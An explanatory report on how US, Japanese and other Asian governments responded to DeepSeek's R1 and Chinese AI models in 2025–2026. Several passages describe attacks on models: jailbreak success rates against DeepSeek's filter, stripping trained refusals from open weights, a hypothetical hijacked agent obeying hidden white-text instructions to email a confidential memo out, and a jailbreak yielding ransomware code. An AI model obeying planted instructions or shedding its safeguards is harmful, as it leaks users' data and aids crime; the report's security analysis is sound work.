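# How the US and Japanese governments responded to Chinese AI models after DeepSeek, 2025–2026

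## The agencies, the models and the ways a Chinese model reaches a user

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free. The company said R1 performed as well as o1, then one of the strongest models from the American developer OpenAI. Governments in Asia, Europe and North America reacted within weeks. Japan relied mainly on privacy warnings and on rules for its own officials. The United States restricted the use of DeepSeek within government, and a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later ran public tests of Chinese models. The two responses differ partly because the agencies responsible hold different powers. They also address different things, since a Chinese model can reach a user in several ways, and the risks depend on which one.

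### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training it largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and training reinforced whatever had led to a correct answer. The researchers report that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%.

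R1's terms of release mattered as much as its scores. DeepSeek (2025) published the model's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them. The weights are 671 billion numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model without DeepSeek's permission or knowledge. Models released on these terms are usually called "open-weight". On the same day, DeepSeek opened R1 to the public on its website and through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model for a fee.

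DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Guo and colleagues generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to train versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama, from the American company Meta. The label "Chinese model" fits the Llama versions only loosely, since they are American models further trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Chinese models may also be distilled from American ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of V3's initial training. Outsiders cannot settle the matter from what DeepSeek has disclosed. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company does not distinguish the pages it collected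 itself from existing datasets.

### Why governments reacted

The first shock was financial. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value in a single trading session. (It also dates R1's release to 27 January, a week later than DeepSeek's own announcement.) *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* (Lim, 2025) traces the alarm to DeepSeek's December claim that training V3 took just under $6 million of computing power. American developers were spending far more. Washington had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to slow the country's AI industry, and a strong, cheap model from Hangzhou raised the question of how well the restrictions were working.

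The second worry was data. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block on DeepSeek at the end of January. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government use in the first days of February, and South Korea blocked it on government devices on 6 February. In the United States, NASA and the Navy had stopped their employees from using the chatbot. Officials cited security and the handling of user data. The concern about data applies to the copy of the model that DeepSeek runs itself, and much less to a copy that someone has downloaded.

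### Three routes to a user

A person who "uses DeepSeek" may be doing any of three things, and the answers to the obvious questions differ for each.

| | DeepSeek's hosted service (app, website, API) | Downloaded weights on the user's own servers | Another company's product built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the text | DeepSeek, in China | Nobody outside the organisation | The company that runs the product |
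| Which safeguards remain | Refusals learned in training, plus DeepSeek's filter | Refusals learned in training, unless the operator removes them | Whatever the company keeps or adds |
| Who can inspect the model | DeepSeek; outsiders can only send questions and study the answers | The operator, and anyone else who downloads the same weights | The company; its customers usually cannot |

**The hosted service.** DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it directly collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. It lists training its models among the uses of that data and reserves the right to share it with law enforcement and other public authorities. Under an earlier policy, the data was also stored on servers in China. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, stresses that what a European user types goes straight to the Chinese company, without passing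 through a foreign subsidiary. He also cites the security firm Wiz, which in January 2025 found an openly accessible DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of chat histories and access keys.

The hosted service, though, is the best protected of the three against misuse. It has two layers of safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from answering harmful requests. The first is a tendency to refuse, which the model learns in training and which is part of the weights, so it is included in every copy of them. The second is a filter outside the model. Guo and colleagues explain that after each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a checklist of eleven standards, and the system uses V3's review to decide whether to withdraw the answer. One standard requires compliance with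 local laws and policies, presumably Chinese ones, since the service is in Hangzhou.

The second layer provides most of the protection against jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers what its safeguards should refuse. Guo and colleagues attached jailbreaking instructions, drawn from a collection of 2,232, to their own test questions. The filter cut the share of R1's answers that were unsafe from 85.9% to 4.3%, mainly because the system rejected 87.3% of the requests outright. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, with an OpenAI model as the judge, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution, though the company had little reason to exaggerate how badly its model performs without the filter.

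When an organisation runs **downloaded weights**, the text stays on its own machines. At one byte per parameter, the full R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, far too much for an office computer, but the smallest distilled version, with 1.5 billion parameters, will run on a laptop. The download does not include the filter, and Guo and colleagues advise developers to build their own. The operator can also remove the model's trained refusals through further training. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, NIST (2026) says that people who host open-weight models can get around their safeguards. That applies to American open-weight models too.

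Models are easiest to inspect on this route, because a tester can run the same weights as often as she likes without the developer changing the model between tests. According to Christakis, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models this way, so its results describe the models without the chatbot's filters and cannot be assumed to apply to the chatbot. But weights are numbers that an engineer cannot read line by line like a program, and a test that finds no faults does not prove that none are hidden. The security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 files, but it did find altered versions, posted by other people, that could run arbitrary code on the computer that loaded them.

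**A third party's product.** A software firm can build R1 into a translation tool or a document assistant, and the customer may never learn which model is underneath. The firm receives the customer's text and decides where to process it. Two such products can look identical on screen while one runs the weights on a server in Osaka and the other forwards every question to DeepSeek's API, which is the hosted service under another brand. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover outside developers' applications, and DeepSeek leaves those developers to tell their users what happens to personal data. It is hard to establish how many people use Chinese models this way. Christakis reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models (existing models trained further) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on a Chinese model, but that is a share of models, not users.

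### One memo by each route

Suppose an official at a defence ministry wants a half-page summary of a confidential four-page memo on buying patrol boats. The memo gives the highest price the ministry will pay and the names and mobile numbers of two of her colleagues.

If she pastes the memo into DeepSeek's app, all four pages go to a company in China, along with her IP address and details of her device. DeepSeek's filter won't stop this, because nothing in her request is harmful. She can delete the chat, but nobody at the ministry can check whether a copy survives or who has read it. The price is a more serious loss than her colleagues' numbers, even though only the numbers are personal data.

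If the ministry has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own server, the memo stays inside the ministry. The summary may still be inaccurate, and any political slant the model acquired in training remains. If the ministry has also made the model into an agent by connecting it to software that can open files and send email, the agent can be hijacked. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that the agent will read. A boat builder's brochure attached to the memo might contain an instruction in white type to email the whole file to an outside address. The official would not see it, but an agent that followed it would send the memo out from the ministry's own server.

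American models share that weakness, so any comparison between countries is a matter of degree. In NIST's experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new attack that the testers designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

Now suppose she uses a document assistant that the ministry bought from a domestic software firm. The firm receives the memo. The contract determines whether the firm keeps a copy, which model it runs and whether it passes the text to DeepSeek's API. The ministry can demand answers before it buys, but the official has no practical way to find out, so protection on this route has to come from procurement rules rather than a warning to users.

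### The agencies

**CAISI** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's standards body. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models and advises, but does not regulate. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its work as voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The page lists no power to license a model, fine a company or ban a product. It does list assessing the systems of "adversary" countries, a task that NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* connects to President Trump's AI Action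 Plan of 2025.

Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations jointly set up **Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)** in February 2024. According to its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute supports the government's work on AI safety, gathers information and takes part in international efforts. It has published guides on evaluating AI systems and on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Its role is advisory, which fits Japan's approach to AI safety. The factsheet acknowledges that this approach relies mainly on guidelines rather than binding law.

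**The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC)**, an independent commission under Japan's Cabinet Office, is the only regulator of the four. It enforces the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. It can demand reports from businesses, inspect them and order them to change how they handle personal data, but it does not test models. The act extends to foreign companies that serve people in Japan, though enforcing an order against a company in Hangzhou is harder. Other countries have had mixed results. Christakis recounts that DeepSeek suspended its service in South Korea and returned within ten weeks with changes that addressed the privacy regulator's concerns, whereas Italy's ban was still in force a year later. The PPC's mandate is also limited to personal data, so in the memo example it would cover the two colleagues' telephone numbers but not the price of the boats.

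**The Digital Agency**, which is under the Cabinet and headed by the prime minister, runs the modernisation of the Japanese government's own information systems. It sets policy for ministries but has no general authority over AI companies. The agency houses the secretariat of a council that adopted a guideline in May 2025 on how ministries buy and use generative AI. The secretariat had already sent officials a notice on DeepSeek on 6 February 2025, three days after the PPC's own notice, according to Hiroshima University's *Notice Concerning Generated AI such as DeepSeek, etc*.

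## Japan's warnings about DeepSeek, February 2025

Japan's first response to DeepSeek took about ten days. After a debate in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and some remarks by a minister, the PPC issued a notice to the public on 3 February 2025, and ministries received a notice three days later. Both notices are short, and neither forbids anyone to use DeepSeek, although some foreign reports say that Japan "banned" it.

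### The sequence of events

Reporters asked Masaaki Taira, the digital minister, about DeepSeek at his press conference on 28 January, according to a summary of the Digital Agency's record, *平大臣記者会見(令和7年1月28日)* (2025). Three days later, the Budget Committee of the House of Representatives discussed DeepSeek's possible political bias. Itsunori Onodera, a former defence minister and the policy chief of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, told the committee that DeepSeek's chatbot had described the Senkaku Islands as China's inherent territory. Japan administers these uninhabited islands in the East China Sea, and China claims them.

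Accounts of the exchange differ in emphasis. The Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Followed by Japan Issues Deepfake Warning... "Do Not Use Public Officials"* reports that Onodera called DeepSeek dangerous and said people should stop downloading it, and that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba expressed agreement and spoke of the need for trustworthy AI. The news agency Kyodo, in Japan Today's *Japan to outline steps for AI development, use amid DeepSeek rise*, reports a more general reply, in which Ishiba warned that if developers train AI on selected information, arbitrarily or on purpose, that information will spread around the world very quickly. He also promised a basic plan for AI and a bill to go with it. Kyodo added that the government had not announced any restrictions on DeepSeek, so although Ishiba expressed agreement, he does not seem to have accepted the call to stop downloads.

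Onodera's example was also weak evidence about the model, because one reply does not show how often DeepSeek gives that answer or whether a downloaded copy would give it too. The Asia Business Daily reports that ChatGPT did answer the same question differently, replying that the islands "can be considered Japanese territory".

Taira spoke the next day, 1 February, at a lecture in Nago, Okinawa. Some accounts date his remarks to 2 February, when the public broadcaster NHK reported them. The Asia Business Daily, relaying NHK, quotes him as saying that until the data protection concerns were resolved, officials should "refrain from using (DeepSeek) or be cautious if they must use it". He added that the PPC should act if necessary, and that he planned to alert ministries through NISC, the Cabinet Secretariat's cybersecurity centre.

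The PPC published its notice on the Monday. Hiroshima University, which passed both notices on to its staff, gives the main text in English. The PPC notes that DeepSeek's privacy policy, unlike those of other services in Japan, is available only in Chinese and English. It adds that, according to the policy, DeepSeek stores the data it collects, including personal information, on servers in China, and Chinese law applies to that data. MLex's *Japan users warned of DeepSeek's data practices by Japanese privacy regulator* (2025) calls the notice a warning, which fairly describes its purpose. The English excerpt does not advise anyone to avoid the service, accuse DeepSeek of breaking the law or ask the company to change anything.

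The notice to ministries followed on Thursday 6 February from the secretariat of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society, the body through which ministries coordinate their digital policies. According to NHK's report that evening, copied in *Japanese government agencies warned about generative AI developed by China's Deepseek* (2025), the notice built on the PPC's statement. It told government bodies to recognise the risks of using the service and to seek advice from NISC and the Digital Agency before deciding whether to use it. Yoshimasa Hayashi, the chief cabinet secretary, said the government had issued the document to make sure everyone followed its policy. He announced no further measures but said ministries and specialist bodies would continue gathering information about AI.

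| | Taira's remarks, 1 February | PPC's notice, 3 February | Secretariat's notice, 6 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Government officials | People in Japan who use DeepSeek's service | Ministries and other government bodies |
| Power used | None; he was giving a lecture | The PPC's general task of informing the public, with no use of its enforcement powers | The council's role in coordinating ministries |
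| Effect | Advises officials to refrain, or to take care | Informs users where their data goes and which law applies | Advises ministries to consult two bodies before they decide |

### Whether Japan banned DeepSeek

The two Japanese notices do not support the reports of a ban. The notice to ministries left decisions about DeepSeek to each ministry, and neither notice restricted companies or private citizens. Other governments did impose bans that year. In July, for example, the Czech government banned its public administration from using any of the company's services, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

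The Asia Business Daily's headline has Japan telling officials not to use DeepSeek, but the article quotes Taira allowing for cautious use. The article also describes Taiwan's ban and restrictions in Italy and the United States, so a hurried reader could easily mistake Japan for another country that had banned or restricted DeepSeek.

The notice's title calls it a *jimu renraku*, or "office communication", the format Japanese ministries use to pass requests and information to one another. An office communication has no legal force of its own, but it can still influence what officials do. After 6 February, an official who wanted to use DeepSeek's app would have had to make the case to NISC and to the Digital Agency, whose minister had just said publicly that officials should refrain. Many would presumably have chosen another tool. The notice may therefore have worked almost like a ban for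 ministries, although a ministry with a good reason could still use the app.

The strictest restriction on officials predated DeepSeek's R1 and also applied to American services. In May 2023 the ministries agreed on common rules for using ChatGPT and similar tools at work. The Council for the Promotion of Digital Society's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025), a later version of that agreement, has a separate section on cloud services that anyone can use by accepting standard terms. The government's common security standards prohibit officials from entering confidential information into these services. Officials were therefore already barred from pasting a confidential memo into DeepSeek's app or the public version of ChatGPT. The February notice gave them a reason to ask for advice even when the material was harmless.

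The government kept using the notice as it wrote more general rules. The Digital Agency's *〇〇省 生成 AI システム利活用ルール（ひな形 Ver1.0）* (2025), which accompanies the council's May 2025 guideline, is a template each ministry can use to write its own rules for staff. In a note near the top, the agency asks staff to check the DeepSeek notice as well.

### What Japanese privacy law requires

Both notices are based on concern about where data goes. The relevant law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, has separate rules for private businesses and public bodies, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025). For businesses, the main rule on sending personal data abroad is Article 28.

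For example, a travel agency in Kobe might want to paste part of its customer database into DeepSeek's app to have it write letters to customers. If this counts as providing personal data to a third party in a foreign country, the agency generally needs each customer's consent beforehand. Before asking, it must tell the customers which country the data will go to, how that country protects personal information, and what the recipient does to protect it.

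Article 28 has two main exceptions. The agency does not need this consent if the recipient is in a country whose protection the PPC has recognised as equivalent to Japan's. The PPC has recognised the European Economic Area countries and the United Kingdom, but not China. The agency also does not need consent if the recipient has a system of safeguards that meets Japanese standards, for instance under a contract between the two companies. An agency that has only accepted DeepSeek's standard terms would struggle to show that such a system exists.

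Typing data into a chatbot may count as providing it to a third party, depending partly on what the company does with it. In a general caution about generative AI in June 2023, *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等* (2023), the PPC warned businesses that they might break the law if they entered personal data without consent and the AI company then used it for anything besides producing the answer. Training a model, which DeepSeek's privacy policy allows, is one such use. The caution applied to all chatbots, whatever their country of origin.

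If a customer instead types her own passport number into the app, Article 28 does not apply, because she gives her data directly to DeepSeek and no Japanese business sends it abroad. DeepSeek still has duties under the Japanese act, but nobody has to explain China's legal system to her before she does so. The PPC partly fills this gap with its notice, which identifies in Japanese the country the data goes to and whose law applies there. This is close to the information the travel agency would have had to give its customers.

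The PPC included the second fact because Chinese law gives the state ways to obtain data. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The excerpt of the notice does not mention that law or claim that Chinese authorities had obtained any Japanese user's data. It reports what the privacy policy said, which is much weaker evidence than an inspection of the company's systems. DeepSeek later revised the policy. The new version is dated 14 February, eleven days after the PPC's notice, and names the Hangzhou company as the controller of the data.

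In June 2023 the PPC had issued a caution directly to OpenAI, an American company, which it summarised in *OpenAI に対する注意喚起の概要* (2023). Among other things, it told OpenAI to inform people in Japanese of the purposes for which it used their personal information. The PPC's remark that DeepSeek's policy existed only in Chinese and English reflects the same concern, but this time it addressed users rather than the company. The PPC's published statements therefore suggest that it did not single out a Chinese company for harsh treatment.

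### Why the notices do not reach downloaded weights

If the travel agency downloads R1's weights and runs them on a server in Kobe, Article 28 does not apply, because the agency sends no data abroad and DeepSeek receives none. The model's Chinese origin makes no difference, since the article covers transfers based on who receives personal data and where they are. The agency must still keep its customers' data secure and use it only for proper purposes, as it would if it used an American model or a spreadsheet.

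The PPC's wording matches this, because its notice refers to data that DeepSeek acquires through the use of its service, and a downloaded copy is not that service. The notice to ministries is less clear. Its title refers to using "DeepSeek and other generative AI" at work, which could include a copy on a ministry's own server, but NHK's summary ties the risks to use of the service. A careful official would probably ask for advice in either case.

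A letter-writing tool that the Kobe agency buys from another firm may also raise the question of consent. It does if the tool's maker forwards requests to DeepSeek's API, even though the agency has never opened an account with DeepSeek.

Even when the data stays in Japan, DeepSeek could still give slanted answers about the Senkakus or be misused, and privacy law does not address either concern. Takashi Yoshikawa of Mitsui Bussan Secure Directions, a security company in Tokyo, gave R1 instructions designed to draw out improper answers, and it produced source code for ransomware. The Star's *DeepSeek AI model generates information usable in crime* (2025) reported his results in April, along with a separate analysis by an American security company. Yoshikawa's results do not show how well the code worked or how much it would help a criminal who could already find similar code elsewhere.

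### SoftBank's decision

SoftBank, a technology and telecommunications group, is the clearest example of a Japanese organisation that went further than the government. Chiang and Wang report in *SoftBank suspends DeepSeek usage amid OpenAI collaboration* that it stopped using DeepSeek. SoftBank could have had security reasons, but it also had a commercial one. On 3 February, the day of the PPC's notice, its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, appeared in Japan with Sam Altman of OpenAI to announce a joint venture. SoftBank planned to invest $3 billion a year in the venture and use its AI product in SoftBank's own subsidiaries. That commitment gave SoftBank little reason to keep using a competitor's model, so its decision is weak evidence of how dangerous Japanese businesses thought DeepSeek was.

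### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's response began much like Japan's but quickly became stricter. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* announces a prohibition in its headline, but its text describes a "special warning" that advises agencies and critical infrastructure operators to restrict their use of DeepSeek's products. Premier Cho Jung-tai resolved this ambiguity on 3 February by blocking DeepSeek in all government agencies. Taiwan News reports that, besides privacy, his reasons included possible copyright violations in DeepSeek's data sources and ideological censorship in its training. Japanese politicians had raised a similar political concern in the Diet, but it did not lead to a restriction.

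A Taiwanese government agency also examined the app. It tested the iPhone and Android versions in February and found that both connected to servers in China belonging to Tencent and to cloud platforms belonging to ByteDance, two large Chinese technology companies. The agency could not tell what the app was sending because the traffic was encrypted. Taiwan's ban covered only the public sector. Digital minister Huang Yen-nun told reporters that extending it to private companies would depend on whether DeepSeek had broken Taiwan's data protection law, and that there was not enough evidence of this, according to Taipei Times (2025). TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025) reported on 11 February that his ministry also planned to evaluate DeepSeek's capabilities.

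South Korea's central government responded much as Japan's did. On 4 February its interior ministry wrote to central government agencies and 17 regional governments, asking officials to be careful with generative AI and not to enter personal information. The letter also covered ChatGPT, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Government Issues Official Notice Advising Caution in Using DeepSeek*.

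South Korea's blocks on DeepSeek came from individual ministries and other public bodies, so calling them a single national ban would be inaccurate, though less so than for Japan. Gulf Today's *South Korea ministries, police block DeepSeek access on security concerns* (2025) lists the industry ministry, the defence ministry (on its computers for military use) and the foreign ministry (on computers connected to outside networks). The state nuclear power company had already blocked AI services including DeepSeek. Jiji Press' *韓国省庁・警察、ディープシークへの接続遮断* (2025) adds the police, and links the blocks to DeepSeek's failure to answer written questions from South Korea's privacy regulator about how it handles data.

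The Japanese and South Korean privacy regulators differed more than the two countries' notices to officials did. Japan's regulator had told users what DeepSeek's policy said about their data. South Korea's regulator also started with advice, urging the public on 7 February to be cautious, as The Korea Times' *Korea advises caution over DeepSeek use due to security concerns* (2025) reported. It then investigated, and in April it concluded that DeepSeek had transferred Korean users' data to four companies abroad without proper consent. It ordered DeepSeek to revise its policies and delete the data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

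South Korea's regulator did not treat DeepSeek's origin as a reason to avoid its technology altogether. In March, while downloads of the app were still suspended, the regulator's chair said people should be encouraged to use open-source AI models, The Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee* reports.

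## US restrictions on DeepSeek and the order to test Chinese models, January to August 2025

Within two weeks of R1's release, several American government bodies had blocked DeepSeek on their own equipment, going further than Japan. They cited the company's origin and the location of its servers, not tests of the model. A congressional committee called for testing in April, followed by the Commerce Department in June and the White House in July.

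### The first bans

The Navy was the first to restrict DeepSeek. On 24 January 2025, four days after the release, it told members of its operational staff not to download the model or use it "in any capacity", for work or privately. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes its reason as "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage". The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking the service on 28 January, after employees had used it on government devices for about two days. In February, Senator Budd (2025) and colleagues asked the Pentagon how this use might have affected its networks.

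Around 30 January, the House of Representatives' chief administrative officer told congressional offices that DeepSeek was "under review" and "currently unauthorized for official House use", according to *Navy, Congress Ban DeepSeek as Security Concerns Grow*. That wording suggested a temporary measure, but in June Axios' *Scoop* (2025) still listed DeepSeek among the House's "at least partial bans". The House also restricted American services. Microsoft Copilot was on the same list, and staff could use only the paid version of ChatGPT.

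NASA followed on 31 January, telling employees that DeepSeek's servers "operate outside of the United States", according to Radio Free Asia's *DeepSeek dilemma*. NASA's security centre also blocked the service, NBC DFW reported. Japan's PPC raised much the same concern on 3 February, but it only informed users.

| Body | Date in 2025 | What the restriction covers |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | 24 January | Any use, for work or privately, including downloading the model |
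| House of Representatives | About 30 January | Installation on House-issued phones, computers and tablets, and any official use |
| NASA | 31 January | Use with NASA's data, and access from its devices or networks |
| Texas | 31 January | AI apps affiliated with China, on state-issued devices |
| New York | 10 February | DeepSeek's app on devices and networks that the state manages |
| Virginia | 11 February | Use by employees on state devices, by contractors on state equipment, and by anyone on state wireless networks |
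| Commerce Department bureaus | By mid-March | DeepSeek's apps and websites on government devices |
| Energy Department | By April | DeepSeek's products on the department's devices and on devices that can reach its network |

Most of these rules cover government property or government data, not private use. Wilcox (2025), a manager at the company that runs the Idaho National Laboratory, passed the Energy Department's directive on to contractors. He told them to report any installation of DeepSeek on a device with access to the department's network, but said that what they did on other devices was outside the department's authority. Virginia's rule goes a little further and also bars visitors from using DeepSeek on their own phones over a state office's wireless network.

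The Energy Department's ban also covers downloaded weights. Ewart and Nomura (2025), in *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, told University of Idaho employees that the ban applied to "open weights" models and to any equipment bought with the department's money. A researcher who runs R1 on such a workstation sends no data to China, so concern about data going there cannot justify this part of the ban. The department may have worried about hidden flaws in the weights, or it may have wanted a rule that was easy to enforce. The university also blocked DeepSeek's website and API across its own networks, partly to protect its eligibility for federal research funding.

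No single order covered the whole federal government. The White House confirmed on 28 January that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek, but it had released no findings by mid-February. The federal chief information officer's staff asked agencies whether they were using DeepSeek, in what FedScoop calls a "very informal review". At state level, The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025) adds Tennessee to the list by 21 March, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills of their own.

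### The House China committee's report

On 16 April the bipartisan House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which calls the company "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee alleges that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, slants its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, probably copied American models, and appears to use Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. It relied mostly on other people's findings, which vary in strength.

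On data, the committee cites the security firm Feroot, which found links in DeepSeek's login page to China Mobile, a state-owned telecom company that the Defense Department classifies as a Chinese military company. It acknowledges that nobody has confirmed how much data passes this way. Yet in the next paragraph it concludes that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels through networks the Chinese government controls.

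The House Select Committee on China's main figure on censorship comes from Promptfoo, which put politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek's chatbot. The committee reports that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on such topics in 85% of cases. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), gives the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". Someone who read only the release could conclude that DeepSeek censors most of its answers on any subject.

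The committee considers it "highly likely" that DeepSeek distilled American models in breach of their owners' terms. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its protections to extract its models' reasoning and had used its models to grade answers for training. OpenAI can see such activity on its own service, but it competes with DeepSeek, and the committee cites an unpublished document. The press release omits "highly likely" and states that DeepSeek trained its model on unlawfully obtained material.

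The evidence on chips is an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half of them were H20s, which the committee was asking the government to add to its export controls.

Most of the committee's recommendations concern those controls, but two directly concern Chinese models. The committee wanted to ban federal purchases of any model from China, not only DeepSeek's, and the use of such models on government devices. It also wanted the Commerce Department and other agencies to monitor Chinese progress, and the government to develop standard benchmarks with American companies and evaluate the most advanced models. It did not propose delaying the ban until those evaluations were done. The report opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive who said the US lead over China was closer to three months than the 18 months some in the industry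 claimed. Without its own measurements, the government had little basis for choosing between those figures.

### The bills in Congress

In early February, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which could have replaced the separate bans with one federal rule. ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* compares the bill to the existing policy on TikTok. The bill would give the White House budget office 60 days to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from federal technology, with exceptions for law enforcement and national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'*.

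The sponsors' claims about the evidence changed. In February, Gottheimer said there was evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. A March announcement from Rep. LaHood's office, *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, referred to evidence that the party "could use" it for that purpose.

The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced on 25 June, is broader. Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) explains that it would bar federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries, currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text of the U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* would give a council that oversees the security of federal purchasing 60 days to list such AI. Any exemptions were expected to be mostly for research or testing, according to TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek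 and Chinese AI models banned in government*. Models would be listed based on who developed them, so a Chinese model would belong on the list even if it performed well in every security test.

Neither bill seems to have passed on its own. In April 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Public procurement regulation in No Adversarial AI Act (HR 4142)* still listed the House version of the June bill as under deliberation, with no action since its introduction. In January 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images shared without consent. But the tracker is selective, and Congress can also write a restriction into a larger defence or intelligence act, so a statutory ban could exist even if neither bill passed.

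### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name and tasks in a press release on 3 June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) summarises the old institute's work as understanding and defining the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them.

CAISI continued much of that work through voluntary standards, agreements with developers and security tests. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to coordinate its testing methods with other departments and to focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security. This seems narrower than the old remit Nextgov describes, since it leaves out speculative risks and those that have little to do with security.

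The rest of the new list is about other countries. CAISI would compare the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and assess how widely people use foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would examine adversaries' systems for security flaws, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors, which are hidden features that let someone who knows about them control or misuse a system. It would also represent American interests abroad by opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation and working to ensure "US dominance" of international AI standards.

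Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. CAISI's task list partly supports both views, because CAISI was still responsible for testing dangerous capabilities but now also had to track a competitor.

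The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had already restricted DeepSeek before CAISI tested it. In March, Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on govt devices* (2025) reported an email telling staff not to "download, view, access" any DeepSeek application or website. The quoted wording does not mention model weights that a tester runs on a separate machine.

### What the AI Action Plan requires and recommends

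The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 (text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Two sections cover tests of Chinese models. The section on free speech recommends that CAISI study advanced Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The later section, on national security, repeats most of what Lutnick had announced seven weeks earlier.

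| Subject | Lutnick's statement, June | Action Plan, July |
|---|---|---|
| Party talking points and censorship | No separate task | CAISI should research them in Chinese models and publish evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Capabilities of US and adversary systems | CAISI will lead assessments | The security evaluations "should include" them |
| Adoption of foreign AI and the state of competition | CAISI will lead assessments | The security evaluations "should include" them |
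| Security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence | CAISI will lead evaluations of adversaries' systems | CAISI should evaluate them with national security agencies, including in critical infrastructure |

The plan does not define "malign foreign influence". The phrase could cover a model that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan because of its training, or a deliberate campaign to mislead Americans through a chatbot. A test of the model's answers could detect the slant in both cases, but it would not show whether anyone intended it.

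The plan requires none of the actions in the table's last column, which all appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The White House (2025) says the plan's objective is to "articulate policy recommendations", and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) used the same term the following January. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* calls the goals "nonbinding". The plan gives CAISI no deadline for testing Chinese models, no list of models and no extra money for the work. It also does not specify what should happen if a model does badly.

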